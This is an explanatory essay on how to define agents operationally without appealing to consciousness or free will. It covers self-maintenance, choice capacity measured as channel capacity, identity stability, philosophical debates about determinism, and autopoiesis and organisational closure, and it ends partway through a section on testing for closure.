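# Defining agents without consciousness or free will: self-maintenance, choice capacity and identity stability

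## What an operational definition of an agent is

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about what makes a system an agent. In a long philosophical tradition, an agent must have a mind, with beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its actions. Other researchers have looked for definitions that require nothing inner, such as consciousness, free will or a soul, and that an outsider could check by observing a system and interfering with it. They mainly propose checking whether the system keeps itself going, has more than one effective course of action open to it, and stays the same thing over time.

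The ordinary meaning of "agency" leaves some cases unclear. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives several examples: a Khepera (a small wheeled laboratory robot) moving around an arena, a protocell (a chemical system simpler than any living cell) pumping ions across its membrane, a bird gliding on the wind, and the shaking hands of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

Neither movement nor energy use reliably separates actions from other events. The patient's hands move during a tremor, but most people would deny that the patient is moving them. An energy test would count a system as acting when it powers what happens from its own supply, as the protocell does when it pushes ions where they would not drift by themselves. The tremor would pass this test, because it runs on the patient's own muscles. The gliding bird is harder to classify. It uses almost no energy, and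 being pushed by the wind is not usually an action, yet the bird turns that push into flight towards a target with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that gliding is ambiguous on an energy test.

### Agency as intentional action

The standard conception of agency in philosophy instead starts from intentional action and explains all other action through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this conception to work by Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. Suppose a woman turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She did not intend to alert him, but doing so still counts as her action because the same event was also her turning on the light, which she did intend. To act intentionally is, roughly, to act for a reason, which means having a goal and some idea of how to reach it.

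The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. An example from Davidson shows why "in the right way" is needed. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, the thought unnerves him, and his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not perform an action.

The theory seems too demanding for a bacterium. Philosophers usually take beliefs and desires to be mental representations, meaning states with content that can figure in reasoning, and it is doubtful that a bacterium has any. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language and that only humans therefore have them. On that view, the gliding bird does not act. Philosophers also have no generally accepted account of what a mental representation is, so nobody can test a protocell for one.

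Defenders of the standard theory can fairly reply that it describes one central kind of agency and that simpler kinds may exist alongside it, but this leaves the simpler kinds without an account. Pacherie (2026) similarly complains in *Agency* that philosophers throughout the tradition start from human intentional action and then find it hard to give a positive description of anything more elementary. Using "agent" in the broadest sense doesn't help either, because any two things in causal contact act on each other, as acid acts on metal, and agents would be everywhere. A useful definition has to include some systems without settling whether they have minds, while still excluding most things.

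### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition states which procedure or measurement determines whether a term applies. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down and he had to devise new ones. He wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

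Bridgman's main example was length. A metre stick can measure the distance to a goal post but not to the moon, so astronomers time a light signal there and back. That doesn't work for the stars, whose distances require longer chains of inference. Bridgman held that, strictly, each set of operations defines a separate concept that deserves its own name. But he allowed scientists to keep a single name as long as the procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be carried out.

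Philosophers have since generally rejected this as a theory of meaning. One problem is that if "temperature" meant only the reading of a certain thermometer, nobody could ever discover that the thermometer was wrong. But even if "agent" means more than any test captures, it is still useful to specify a test, so that two people who disagree about the protocell know what to check.

To make a plain phrase such as "keeps itself going" operational, an experimenter has to state which activity to switch off, how long to wait, and what would count as the system ceasing to exist. Bridgman's warning about names also applies, because starving a bacterium in a dish and calculating with a table of probabilities for a simulated creature are different operations. If researchers call both of them tests of self-maintenance, they need to give some reason to think both would produce the same result in a case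 where both are possible.

### The circle in earlier definitions

Computer scientists and roboticists proposed many definitions of "agent" in the 1990s, and Barandiaran and colleagues collected some of them. In their 1995 artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes defined an agent in 1994 as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex and changing environment. In 2000, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman described an agent as a system that "can act on its own behalf in an ...".

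Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a formal definition that would separate software agents from ordinary programs. After reviewing earlier proposals in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it will sense later.

Most of these definitions can be criticized for explaining "agent" by "action", "goal" or "sensing" while leaving those words to intuition. Anyone unsure whether the protocell is an agent will be unsure whether it acts, for the same reasons. The definitions also leave it unclear whether a thermostat is an agent. Its metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch, which changes the temperature the strip is later exposed to. It is unclear whether this bending counts as sensing, since a stone also warms in the sun and gives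 off heat to the air around it. It is also unclear whether the thermostat has an agenda of its own or only its owner's. A reader has to answer these questions before Franklin and Graesser's definition can be used to classify the thermostat.

Kauffman also tentatively proposed that a system able to act on its own behalf must be able to reproduce and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle, the kind of repeatable energy conversion that an engine performs. A chemist could look for these abilities to identify a class of systems, but they don't distinguish the systems' actions from their other movements, so they don't settle whether the gliding is an action.

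"Agent", "action" and "purpose" are defined in terms of one another, so they have no connection to measurement until somebody defines one of them independently. *Agents* describes the same circle, in which an agent does things on purpose, doing involves an agent, and a purpose is some agent's intention. Sowa accepts this as normal for basic terms and points out that Newton's F = ma can define force by mass or mass by force. The comparison is a good one, but Newton's equation was useful because he took acceleration to have an independent definition in terms of space and time, which connected the circle to measurement.

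Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the spread of software built on large language models has made matters worse. Bent's minimum requirements for an agent are a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. However, Bent explains goal-directed behaviour in terms of objectives and multi-step planning, which already involve goals. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) defines an agent by four components: a goal specification, a generator of courses of action, a memory and an interface to an environment. Foster deliberately leaves open what it means for a goal to be satisfied. That may be enough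 for a computer scientist when a user has typed in the goal, but it doesn't help with a bacterium, which has no user to supply one.

### Three criteria that avoid the circle

The criteria named at the start are attempts to supply the missing point of contact.

- **Self-maintenance:** a system's own activity contributes to its continued existence.
- **Choice capacity:** the system could bring about more than one distinguishable outcome by doing one thing rather than another.
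- **Identity stability:** the system remains one and the same individual over time, by a stated test.

Here, "activity" and "doing" mean only that some process, such as a chemical reaction, runs inside the system, or that some variable in it takes one value when it might have taken another. If they meant action in the full sense, the definition would be circular again.

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) measures each criterion in a small artificial world with finitely many states, and states that the results establish nothing about goals, consciousness or real organisms. Even without numbers, the criteria distinguish the puzzle cases. The Khepera can turn left or right and end up in different places, but its driving does nothing to keep it in existence. The protocell's pumping may keep it from bursting, but it is much less clear that the protocell could do anything else.

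These definitions leave out the soul in the sense of an immaterial thing that thinks and wills, which is close to what Descartes meant when he preferred to replace "soul" with "mind". *Body and Soul in Aristotle* points out that Aristotle's conception was far broader and included the processes of nutrition that Descartes wanted to remove from it. For Aristotle, the soul was a general principle of life that plants have too.

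Aristotle's lowest kind of soul is very nearly the first criterion, self-maintenance. In *De Anima (On the Soul)*, he held that self-nutrition is the only psychic power plants possess, and that it "tends to maintain whatever has this power in it". A living thing must cease to be if it is deprived of food. Some thinkers had made fire the cause of growth in living things because it seems to feed and increase itself. Aristotle replied that fire grows without limit as long as there is fuel, whereas a plant or an animal has a limit and a proportion that determine its size.

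Two difficulties in Aristotle's account carry over to modern ones. The first is that he tied food to life by definition, which makes it circular to define life as the capacity to take in food, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* explains. The second is specifying what an organism maintains. Coates and Lennox (2020), in *Aristotle on the Unity of the Nutritive and Reproductive Functions*, begin with the female octopus, which stops eating while she guards her brood and starves to death. Aristotle knew that brooding females do not feed and grow very weak, but he still assigned nutrition and reproduction to a single capacity. Coates and Lennox argue that he could do so because both functions aim at preserving the form, life and being of the individual organism. A criterion based only on whether this particular body survives would have to count the brooding octopus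 as a failure.

### States, bits and interventions

Stating the criteria exactly requires a few tools from probability and information theory. We can introduce them using a box with two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that glows green or red.

The *state* of the box is everything about it now that affects what happens next. In a simple box this may be just the colour of the lamp. A *transition probability* is the chance that the box passes from one state to another when someone presses a given button. For each button and starting state, the chances of all the possible next states add up to 1, since the box must end up in one of them.

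*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Write X for the button and Y for the lamp. Then

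I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, once one knows which button went down. Suppose that A always gives green, while B is faulty and gives red only half the time. Someone presses the two equally often. Red then comes up one time in four, and the entropy of the lamp is 0.811 bits. Knowing that the button was A leaves no uncertainty and knowing that it was B leaves a full bit, so the average remainder is 0.5. The mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

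That figure depends partly on how often someone presses each button. If they press B only 40 per cent of the time, red comes up one time in five, the entropy of the lamp falls to 0.722 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.4, and the mutual information rises to 0.322, the highest value any mixture of inputs can give. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It depends on how the box is wired and not on how anyone uses it, so it is a natural measure of what a system could bring about, as distinct from what it usually does.

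| Box | Entropy of lamp, equal presses | Mutual information, equal presses | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives green, B gives red | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A gives green, B gives red half the time | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Both buttons give green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp is random whichever button goes down | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The random lamp is as unpredictable as a fair coin, but its buttons control nothing, so unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of choice capacity. A box with a single button also has zero capacity, however often its lamp changes, because there is no other input to compare with. Tsiokos therefore checks the method on a system with only one available action, which must have a capacity of 0 bits over any number of steps.

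The remaining tool is *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value to see what changes as a result. Suppose that the buttons have no connection to the lamp, and that a hidden timer alternates between pulling down A while lighting the lamp green and pulling down B while lighting it red. An observer who only keeps records will find that button and lamp match perfectly, with 1 bit of mutual information. Now suppose the observer holds down B when the timer is due to pull down A. The lamp still turns green. The capacity calculated from interventions is zero. The observer also learns that the full state of the box includes the position of the timer as well as the colour of the lamp.

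Tsiokos includes the same pitfall in the tests. A schedule outside the system's control yields 1 bit if the modeller wrongly enters it as the system's choice, and 0 bits if the modeller treats it correctly. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results differ because the modeller decides before calculating whether the schedule is the system's action or part of its circumstances. Anyone applying the measure has to make and defend that decision for each system.

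## Whether an agent must be conscious or have free will

None of the three criteria mentions experience or free will. Many philosophers would see this as leaving out the main thing, since adult human beings, the least disputed agents, have conscious experiences and seem to choose what they do. Three claims could lie behind this objection:

- Agency entails consciousness: nothing could be an agent without having experiences.
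- Agency entails free will: nothing could be an agent unless it were free to do otherwise.
- Agency, consciousness and free will tend to occur together, at least in animals, but each could in principle exist without the others.

A definition of "agent" can leave out consciousness and free will if they merely tend to accompany agency, just as a definition of "bird" can leave out flight. But if agency requires either of them, a definition that omits it will probably include things that are not agents.

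Consciousness here means subjective experience. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. Free will is harder to define. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) says that it requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose between, and causal control. An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, and it has causal control when those states make the difference to what it does. On this definition, anything with free will is an agent, but it is less obvious that every agent has free will.

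### The argument for consciousness

The standard theory of action explains an action as a movement caused in the right way by the right beliefs and desires, which seems to leave out the agent. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, objects that beliefs and desires cannot move a body by themselves, because they exist only as states of someone who believes and wants things.

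Helen Steward's alternative draws on developmental psychology. She argues that, from early infancy, humans treat certain things as sources of their own motion and as centres of subjectivity. They assume that these things perceive, want and try, that they own and control a body, and that "he" or "she" is a suitable pronoun for them. Steward calls these assumptions the "agency scheme" and thinks it applies to many animals, though the subjectivity of simpler creatures may be rudimentary.

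Steward is mainly interested in determinism and does not set out to prove that agents are conscious. But her account provides the materials for an argument:

1. To act, a system must want, perceive or try to do something.
2. Wanting, perceiving and trying require a subject.
3. A subject is a centre of subjectivity, and so has experiences.
4. Therefore, an agent must have experiences.

Some philosophers and roboticists deny that all action involves wanting or trying, at least if these are mental representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain "skilled coping", such as driving a car or improvising jazz, by dispositions and direct responses to the situation. Defenders of the standard theory reply that the driver is still going somewhere, so a full explanation has to include a longer-term intention. This reply is reasonable for drivers, but it doesn't apply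 to bacteria, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as minimal agents.

People also do many things without thinking about them. Steward herself mentions pacing aimlessly up and down a room, and the jiggling and twiddling that most of us do all day. These examples show that an action doesn't need a conscious decision, but not that an agent could lack consciousness altogether, because the person jiggling a foot is conscious and just paying attention to something else. A counterexample to the claim that agents must be conscious would have to be something that acts but never experiences anything.

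The claim that wanting requires a subject is plausible if it means only that every desire belongs to something. But the owner need not be a separate thing inside the agent. Alfred Mele made a similar point to philosophers who were looking for a mental state that could play the role of the agent. He replied that a human agent is simply a human being who acts. Similarly, the owner of a robot's stored map could just be the robot.

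The weakest step is the inference from being a subject in this sense to having experiences. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how things should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. He calls such definitions "thin" because they build in few assumptions. They allow an outside observer to have good evidence that a system has beliefs and desires, acts on them and chooses between options, without first establishing that it feels anything. List therefore treats free will as describable from the third person, unlike consciousness, which is essentially first-personal.

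List illustrates the separation with the philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves as a person does but has no experiences. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired much of List's account, denied that zombies are coherent, so the example won't persuade everyone. Conversely, List imagines an "experience machine" that has experiences but doesn't choose or control anything.

Someone who thinks that real desires have to be felt will object that List is describing something else. List acknowledges that some philosophers hold this view, but he defends thin definitions mainly on methodological grounds, because they let two people agree that a robot is pursuing a goal and then argue separately about whether it feels anything. This is a good reason to leave consciousness out of the definition, but it does not prove that an unconscious agent is possible.

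The evidence about infants shows at most that people expect agents to have a point of view, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Steward notes that people also see a big circle on a screen as "trying" to reach a smaller one. She treats this as a partial application of the scheme, but it shows how readily people ascribe trying to things that have no experiences.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, drop consciousness from Steward's account but keep her idea that agents are entities that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment, and in turn affect all three. They deliberately don't require life either, but they do require behaviour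 to reflect what the individual has learned, and they think single-celled organisms fail this test.

### The argument from things being up to the agent

Steward's own conclusion is that agency is incompatible with determinism, a view she calls Agency Incompatibilism. Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens afterwards. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs her main argument roughly as follows:

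1. Whenever an agent acts, some matter is up to the agent.
2. If a matter is up to the agent when it acts, the agent settles that matter then.
3. An agent can settle a matter only if nothing has settled it before.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws have already settled every matter.
5. Therefore, a deterministic world contains no agents.

This requires less than free will usually does. In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, Steward (2009) discusses Joe, who decides to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, her flat is nicer and closer to his work, and he can't think of any reason against it. Some defenders of free will would insist that Joe could have decided the opposite at that moment, with exactly the same past and reasons. Steward replies that such a decision would look like a chance event interfering with Joe, and that freedom shouldn't require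 such interference to be possible.

Steward does require that an agent have power over the details of its action. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but it can take one route or another, go a little faster, or stop to reassess. She holds that an action must have some description under which the agent was able not to do it, even if instinct made the general type of action unavoidable.

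This probably does not fully escape the problem of chance. If the exact angle of the cat's paw could have been different, but the cat had no control over that angle, the openness adds randomness rather than agency. Steward needs openness in the details that the cat does control, and it is hard to say which details those are.

Philosophers have objected to each of the argument's premises. Some deny that action requires open possibilities and say that an agent need only endorse or intend what it does. Dennett cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" but took full responsibility for his stand. In reply, List argues that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values.

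Clarke objects that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He settles what he believes only at that moment. This could be true even if conditions at the beginning of the universe guaranteed the result, because the past and Clarke would settle the matter in different senses. "Up to you" also has more than one meaning. When a student asks whether she may arrange her studies in a certain way, a professor can say "it's up to you" without taking a position on determinism.

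In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) concedes that adding "at a time" does not remove the ambiguity and that she had concentrated too much on one compatibilist theory. But she maintains that the ordinary concept of agency uses the stronger sense of "settle", and that this is an empirical claim for psychologists to investigate. She admits that she has no conclusive argument, and she found the best-known experiments on the question inadequate.

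Even if the psychology supported her, it would only describe how people think about agents. If physicists then established determinism, we could conclude either that there are no agents or that the ordinary concept of an agent includes a mistake. I think most people would choose the second, since they would still need a word to distinguish the cat's stalking from its shedding hair.

Physics might allow the openness Steward needs. Potter (2025) argues in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* that modern physics does not support the idea that historical conditions fix our choices in advance. But if the whole world is indeterministic, so is the behaviour of stones, and indeterminism can't be what distinguishes agents from everything else. List (2023) makes the related point in *Agential possibilities* that if a random quantum event in the brain tipped someone towards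 coffee instead of tea, this would not by itself give the person control over the choice.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

The remaining premise is that determinism settles everything in advance. List (2012) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that this need not be true of agents. Even if the complete physical state of the world allows only one future, the state of an agent and its surroundings, described in the coarser terms used to explain behaviour, may be compatible with several.

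A small robot arrives at a fork in a path. Tiny jolts along the way have moved a counter inside it to 1, 2, 3 or 4. The robot goes left if the number is odd and right if it is even. Our coarse description records where the robot is but leaves out the jolts and the counter.

| Counter on arrival | Coarse state now | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the fork | On the left path |
| 2 | At the fork | On the right path |
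| 3 | At the fork | On the left path |
| 4 | At the fork | On the right path |

Each row has exactly one outcome, so the robot is deterministic. But all four rows have the same coarse state, "at the fork", which has two possible successors. If the four counter values are equally likely, someone who knows only the coarse state has 1 bit of uncertainty about where the robot goes next, which knowing the counter would remove.

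In the example, the coarse state *supervenes* on the detailed one, meaning that it can't differ unless some detail differs. It is also *multiply realisable*, meaning that several detailed states produce the same coarse state. Together, these two features allow a deterministic process to be indeterministic under a coarser description.

Alternative possibilities are not enough to make something an agent. A spinning coin also has one coarse state and two possible successors, but nobody thinks it chooses heads. List therefore adds an explanatory requirement. When economists explain a purchase, they assume that the consumer had several options, evaluated them and picked one, so the explanation only works if there were alternatives. He argues that we should take such alternatives seriously when treating the system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the available rival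 explanations.

List applies this test to a chess computer that evaluates all legal moves and plays the best one. We could describe it as choosing, or equally as a rule that takes each position to the next. A thermostat also has an adequate mechanical explanation, so List does not ascribe free will to either. But he thinks we can't explain human behaviour without referring to choice, and that the same may be true of sufficiently complex AI systems.

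If List is right, an intentional agent has at least much of what he means by free will. It has alternatives because intentional explanation presupposes them, and it has causal control if its goals and beliefs make the difference to its actions. Free will in this sense requires neither indeterminism nor experience. The argument applies to a bacterium only if its behaviour also calls for an intentional explanation.

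Critics deny that the levels can be kept so separate. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter builds a probabilistic model on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. In that model, physical determinism does rule out alternatives for the agent. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information is relevant to what an agent can do.

The robot shows why this is a serious objection. If the counter reads 1, the robot will go left because of its own internal state. It seems odd to say that going right is possible for the robot merely because we chose a description that omits the counter. List can answer that "possible for the agent" always means possible given the agent-level state, and that our best theories of behaviour, rather than our preferences, determine which state that is. This is a good answer for people if psychology is indispensable,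 but a poor one for the robot, because the counter gives a simple and complete explanation of which way it goes.

### Deliberation and agent determinism

Other researchers try to specify what must happen inside an agent without first resolving the free will debate. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to predict the probable outcome of each available action, and be able to reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

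In their example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. There is a 0.8 chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise has a utility of +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. The expected utility of walking is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3.

If the bus has a higher expected utility than −3, the person should take it. Adlam and colleagues require only that an agent be able to compare options in roughly this way and act reliably on the result. They don't suppose that real people do this arithmetic or always choose the best option.

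The alternatives in this account are actions that the agent represents and compares. The process can be deterministic or partly random, but not entirely random. Adlam and colleagues say they are neutral between theories of free will, and they don't mention experience in any of their conditions.

They then use the conditions to show that a purely quantum system could not be an agent. Building a model involves copying information from the environment, and deliberating involves copying the model to try out a different action in each copy. But the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Even if the system started with unlimited copies, its dynamics would not let it compare the simulated outcomes and reliably carry out the best action. Agents therefore need parts that behave classically and can store stable, copyable records. This makes it harder to locate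 free will in quantum physics, because deliberation requires a reliability that purely quantum systems lack.

The main drawback of the account is that it excludes many simple systems. A thermostat does not compare options, and a bacterium probably doesn't either. Adlam and colleagues accept this, saying that they are interested in the kind of agency people show in everyday deliberation and that other fields may need other concepts. They also cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with different outcomes. But these experiments measured how people experience their own actions, so they are weak evidence about what a creature needs to act.

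A world-model is also internal, but a tester may be able to infer one from what a system can do. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model.

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) think such accounts still do not explain how an act begins. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing goals, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent's own laws help determine what its parts do.

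They begin with a difficulty for anyone who gives coarse states a causal role. Write x for the detailed state of a system and X for its coarse state, which is some function b of the details, so that X = b(x). Suppose that the next detailed state depends on both:

next x = p(x, X).

Since X is just b(x), we can substitute it and get

next x = p(x, b(x)),

which depends on x alone. The coarse state has dropped out. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that it is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the physical process without affecting it. In the robot's case, once we know the counter and the rule, the label "at the fork" adds nothing. Defenders of List can reply that he uses a different test of causation, on which a state is a cause if changing it would systematically change the action. But the substitution does show that having alternatives at the coarse level is not enough to give that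 level any influence of its own.

To avoid this result, Ohmura and colleagues add a second law. The system contains adjustable functions, which might be small neural networks, and a list of symbols specifying an equation that the functions should satisfy. A feedback process changes the functions' physical details until the equation holds. Meanwhile, a separate law can change the list, and therefore the equation.

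For example, let X double a number and Y add 3 to it, and suppose the current equation requires X and Y to give the same result in either order. Starting from 5, adding 3 and then doubling gives 16, while doubling and then adding 3 gives 13, so the error is 3. The feedback process can remove this error by gradually reducing the number Y adds from 3 to 0. The system then stays at rest until the second law replaces the equation with a new one, which creates a new error. Ohmura and colleagues identify this change of equation with the beginning of an act, and the law that produces it with the role of the "I".

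Agent determinism thus defines agency by the source of an action, not by whether the future is open. Laws may determine what happens next, as long as some of them belong to the agent. The "I" is a role in a mechanism, and the equations do not require it to be conscious.

But it is less clear that the second law is independent in an interesting way. In any real machine, the list of symbols would have to be stored physically. If we include that storage in the detailed state, we again have one physical system following one set of laws, and we can repeat the substitution. Ohmura and colleagues accept that their system obeys physics, so the independence seems to hold between two parts of a physical system. A thermostat with a timer that lowers its setting at night has a somewhat similar structure, although its goal is a fixed temperature rather than a relation between functions. Ohmura and colleagues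 also admit that it is not yet clear how a system would determine meaningful goals for itself.

### What a silent definition commits itself to

A definition based on self-maintenance, choice capacity and identity stability mentions neither consciousness nor free will, but it can still imply that agents need not be conscious. If the three criteria are sufficient for agency, any system that meets them is an agent, whether or not it feels anything. Agency then does not require consciousness, unless only conscious systems can meet the criteria. If the criteria are only necessary, they leave open whether agents must be conscious, but they do not fully define an agent.

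The definition also has to allow for agents in a deterministic world. In the previous section's simplest example, button A always turned the lamp green and button B always turned it red. That box is deterministic, yet its channel capacity is 1 bit. Steward would have to say that channel capacity measures something other than agency.

Determinism doesn't affect the measure because "could" is conditional here, meaning that the lamp would turn red if someone pressed B. List rejects this interpretation as too weak. He imagines a person with an obsession so deep that they can only ever try to do one thing. It may still be true that they would succeed at something else if they tried, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that they can do it. Similarly, the box's measured capacity would still be 1 bit if a mechanism that couldn't press B operated it. Anyone who uses choice capacity to define agency must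 therefore either accept alternatives that the system can never take or also check which inputs the system's own workings can produce.

The definition leaves open whether determinism is true and whether any particular agent is conscious. Meeting it is not enough for moral responsibility, which requires further abilities, such as moral understanding. A system that fails the tests could still have experiences. List's passive experience machine, for example, would feel something despite having no choice capacity.

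## Self-maintenance

Self-maintenance requires that a system's own activity contribute to its continued existence. Lasting a long time is not enough, because many things last for other reasons.

A boulder persists because chemical bonds hold it together. Nothing has to happen inside it, and it will stay roughly as it is until an outside force breaks it up. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, calls such things conservative structures and counts crystals, molecules and planetary systems among them.

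A candle flame persists only while wax vapour and oxygen flow through it. A hurricane likewise depends on energy passing from a warm ocean to the colder air above. Physicists call these dissipative structures, which keep their shape by using up energy and vanish when the supply ends. The flame also helps maintain its own supply. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen. The flame would go out if its heat stopped reaching the wax.

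A flame meets the simple definition of self-maintenance. The philosopher Mark Bickhard accepted this but distinguished simple from recursive self-maintenance, as Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues explain in *Life as Plasmas* (2026). A flame sustains its own burning but can't change what it does in order to reach a better environment. A bacterium can do this by sensing how the concentration of food is changing, tumbling, and swimming off in a new direction. A tornado is like the flame in this respect because, as Barandiaran points out, it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

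| | Why it persists | If its energy supply stops | What it can change when conditions worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Chemical bonds | It stays as it is | Nothing |
| Candle flame | It vaporises wax and draws in air | It goes out | Nothing |
| Hurricane | Its winds keep drawing in warm, moist air | It breaks up | Nothing |
| Bacterium | It builds and repairs its own parts | It dies or goes dormant | Its direction, its chemistry and which genes it uses |

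### Parts that produce one another

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components keep the network running and form a boundary that makes it a distinct thing in space. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

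Barandiaran illustrates the idea with a protocell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a membrane molecule. When we add the reactions together, B and C cancel out, so each turn of the cycle converts one F into one extra A, one W and one M. The protocell therefore makes more of the chemicals that drive the cycle, as well as membrane molecules, which assemble themselves into a wall around it.

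Each part depends on the others working at the right rate. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the protocell can replace it. If the membrane lets in too little food, the cycle runs down, and if it lets in too much, the protocell bursts. The cycle also can't start from food alone, because C must already be present to react with it.

*Organisational closure* is a more general version of the same idea. Biologists who use the term define a constraint as something that channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up, and a membrane constrains the movement of food. But enzymes and membranes eventually wear out, so something has to replace them. A system has organisational closure if its own processes produce and maintain the constraints they depend on. It must still be open to matter and energy, because repairs use both.

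López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise in *A Matter of Time* (2026) that a loop of causes is not enough for closure. A thermostat's metal strip and the temperature of the room affect each other, but nothing in this loop makes or repairs the strip. A flame is closer to closure because it produces the air current that feeds it, but it has no specialised parts that build one another. Barandiaran makes the same point about convection cells, the rolling patterns that form in a liquid heated from below. All the molecules contribute to the pattern in much the same way, whereas A, B and M play different roles in the protocell. He does not think the line is sharp, and mentions large rotating thunderstorms as an intermediate case because they have distinct parts and individual histories.

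Dusty plasma, which consists of dust grains suspended in an ionised gas, is another difficult case. The grains repel one another, but the flow of gas onto them can also make them attract at certain distances, and they then form helices. The helices channel the flow that holds them together and fall apart at once if it stops. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that this is closure in inorganic matter and that dusty plasmas meet the physical preconditions for minimal autonomy, although they don't claim that the plasmas are alive. They also acknowledge that laboratory plasmas depend on a voltage and gas flow that the experimenter supplies. This dependence is more serious than a bacterium's need for sugar, because the apparatus also confines the dust, whereas a cell's own membrane confines its contents.

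Hinrichs and colleagues also propose a numerical measure of closure. Roughly, they divide how well a system's past predicts the system's future by how well its surroundings' past predicts it. Because an isolated object could score highly just by staying the same, they add a correction that brings the score close to zero for systems with no connection to their surroundings. But predicting something is different from producing it. A good clock whose speed varies slightly with temperature would probably score highly, even though it doesn't make its own gears.

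### Testing for closure

Interventions are a better way to find out whether a system produces its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a procedure with six steps, which a researcher could apply to the protocell as follows:

1. State what she wants to explain, over what period, and where she thinks the system's boundary is.
2. Identify the parts that change slowly and channel faster processes, such as the membrane.
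3. Draw a graph of which processes produce, repair or regulate which parts, and include anything that comes from outside.
4. Damage a part and see whether the system fails in the way the graph predicts. She also needs controls to rule out general harm, since pouring acid on the protocell would stop everything at once.
5. See whether the protocell restores the damaged part by itself.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and time scales.

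The researcher scores the evidence for each constraint from 0 to 1, which gives a profile rather than a yes or no. For example, a protocell might score 0.9 for its membrane but 0.1 for a pump that the laboratory has to keep replacing. Averaging these scores to 0.5 would hide that the protocell makes its membrane but not its pump. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer this method as a first step, not a finished experimental programme.

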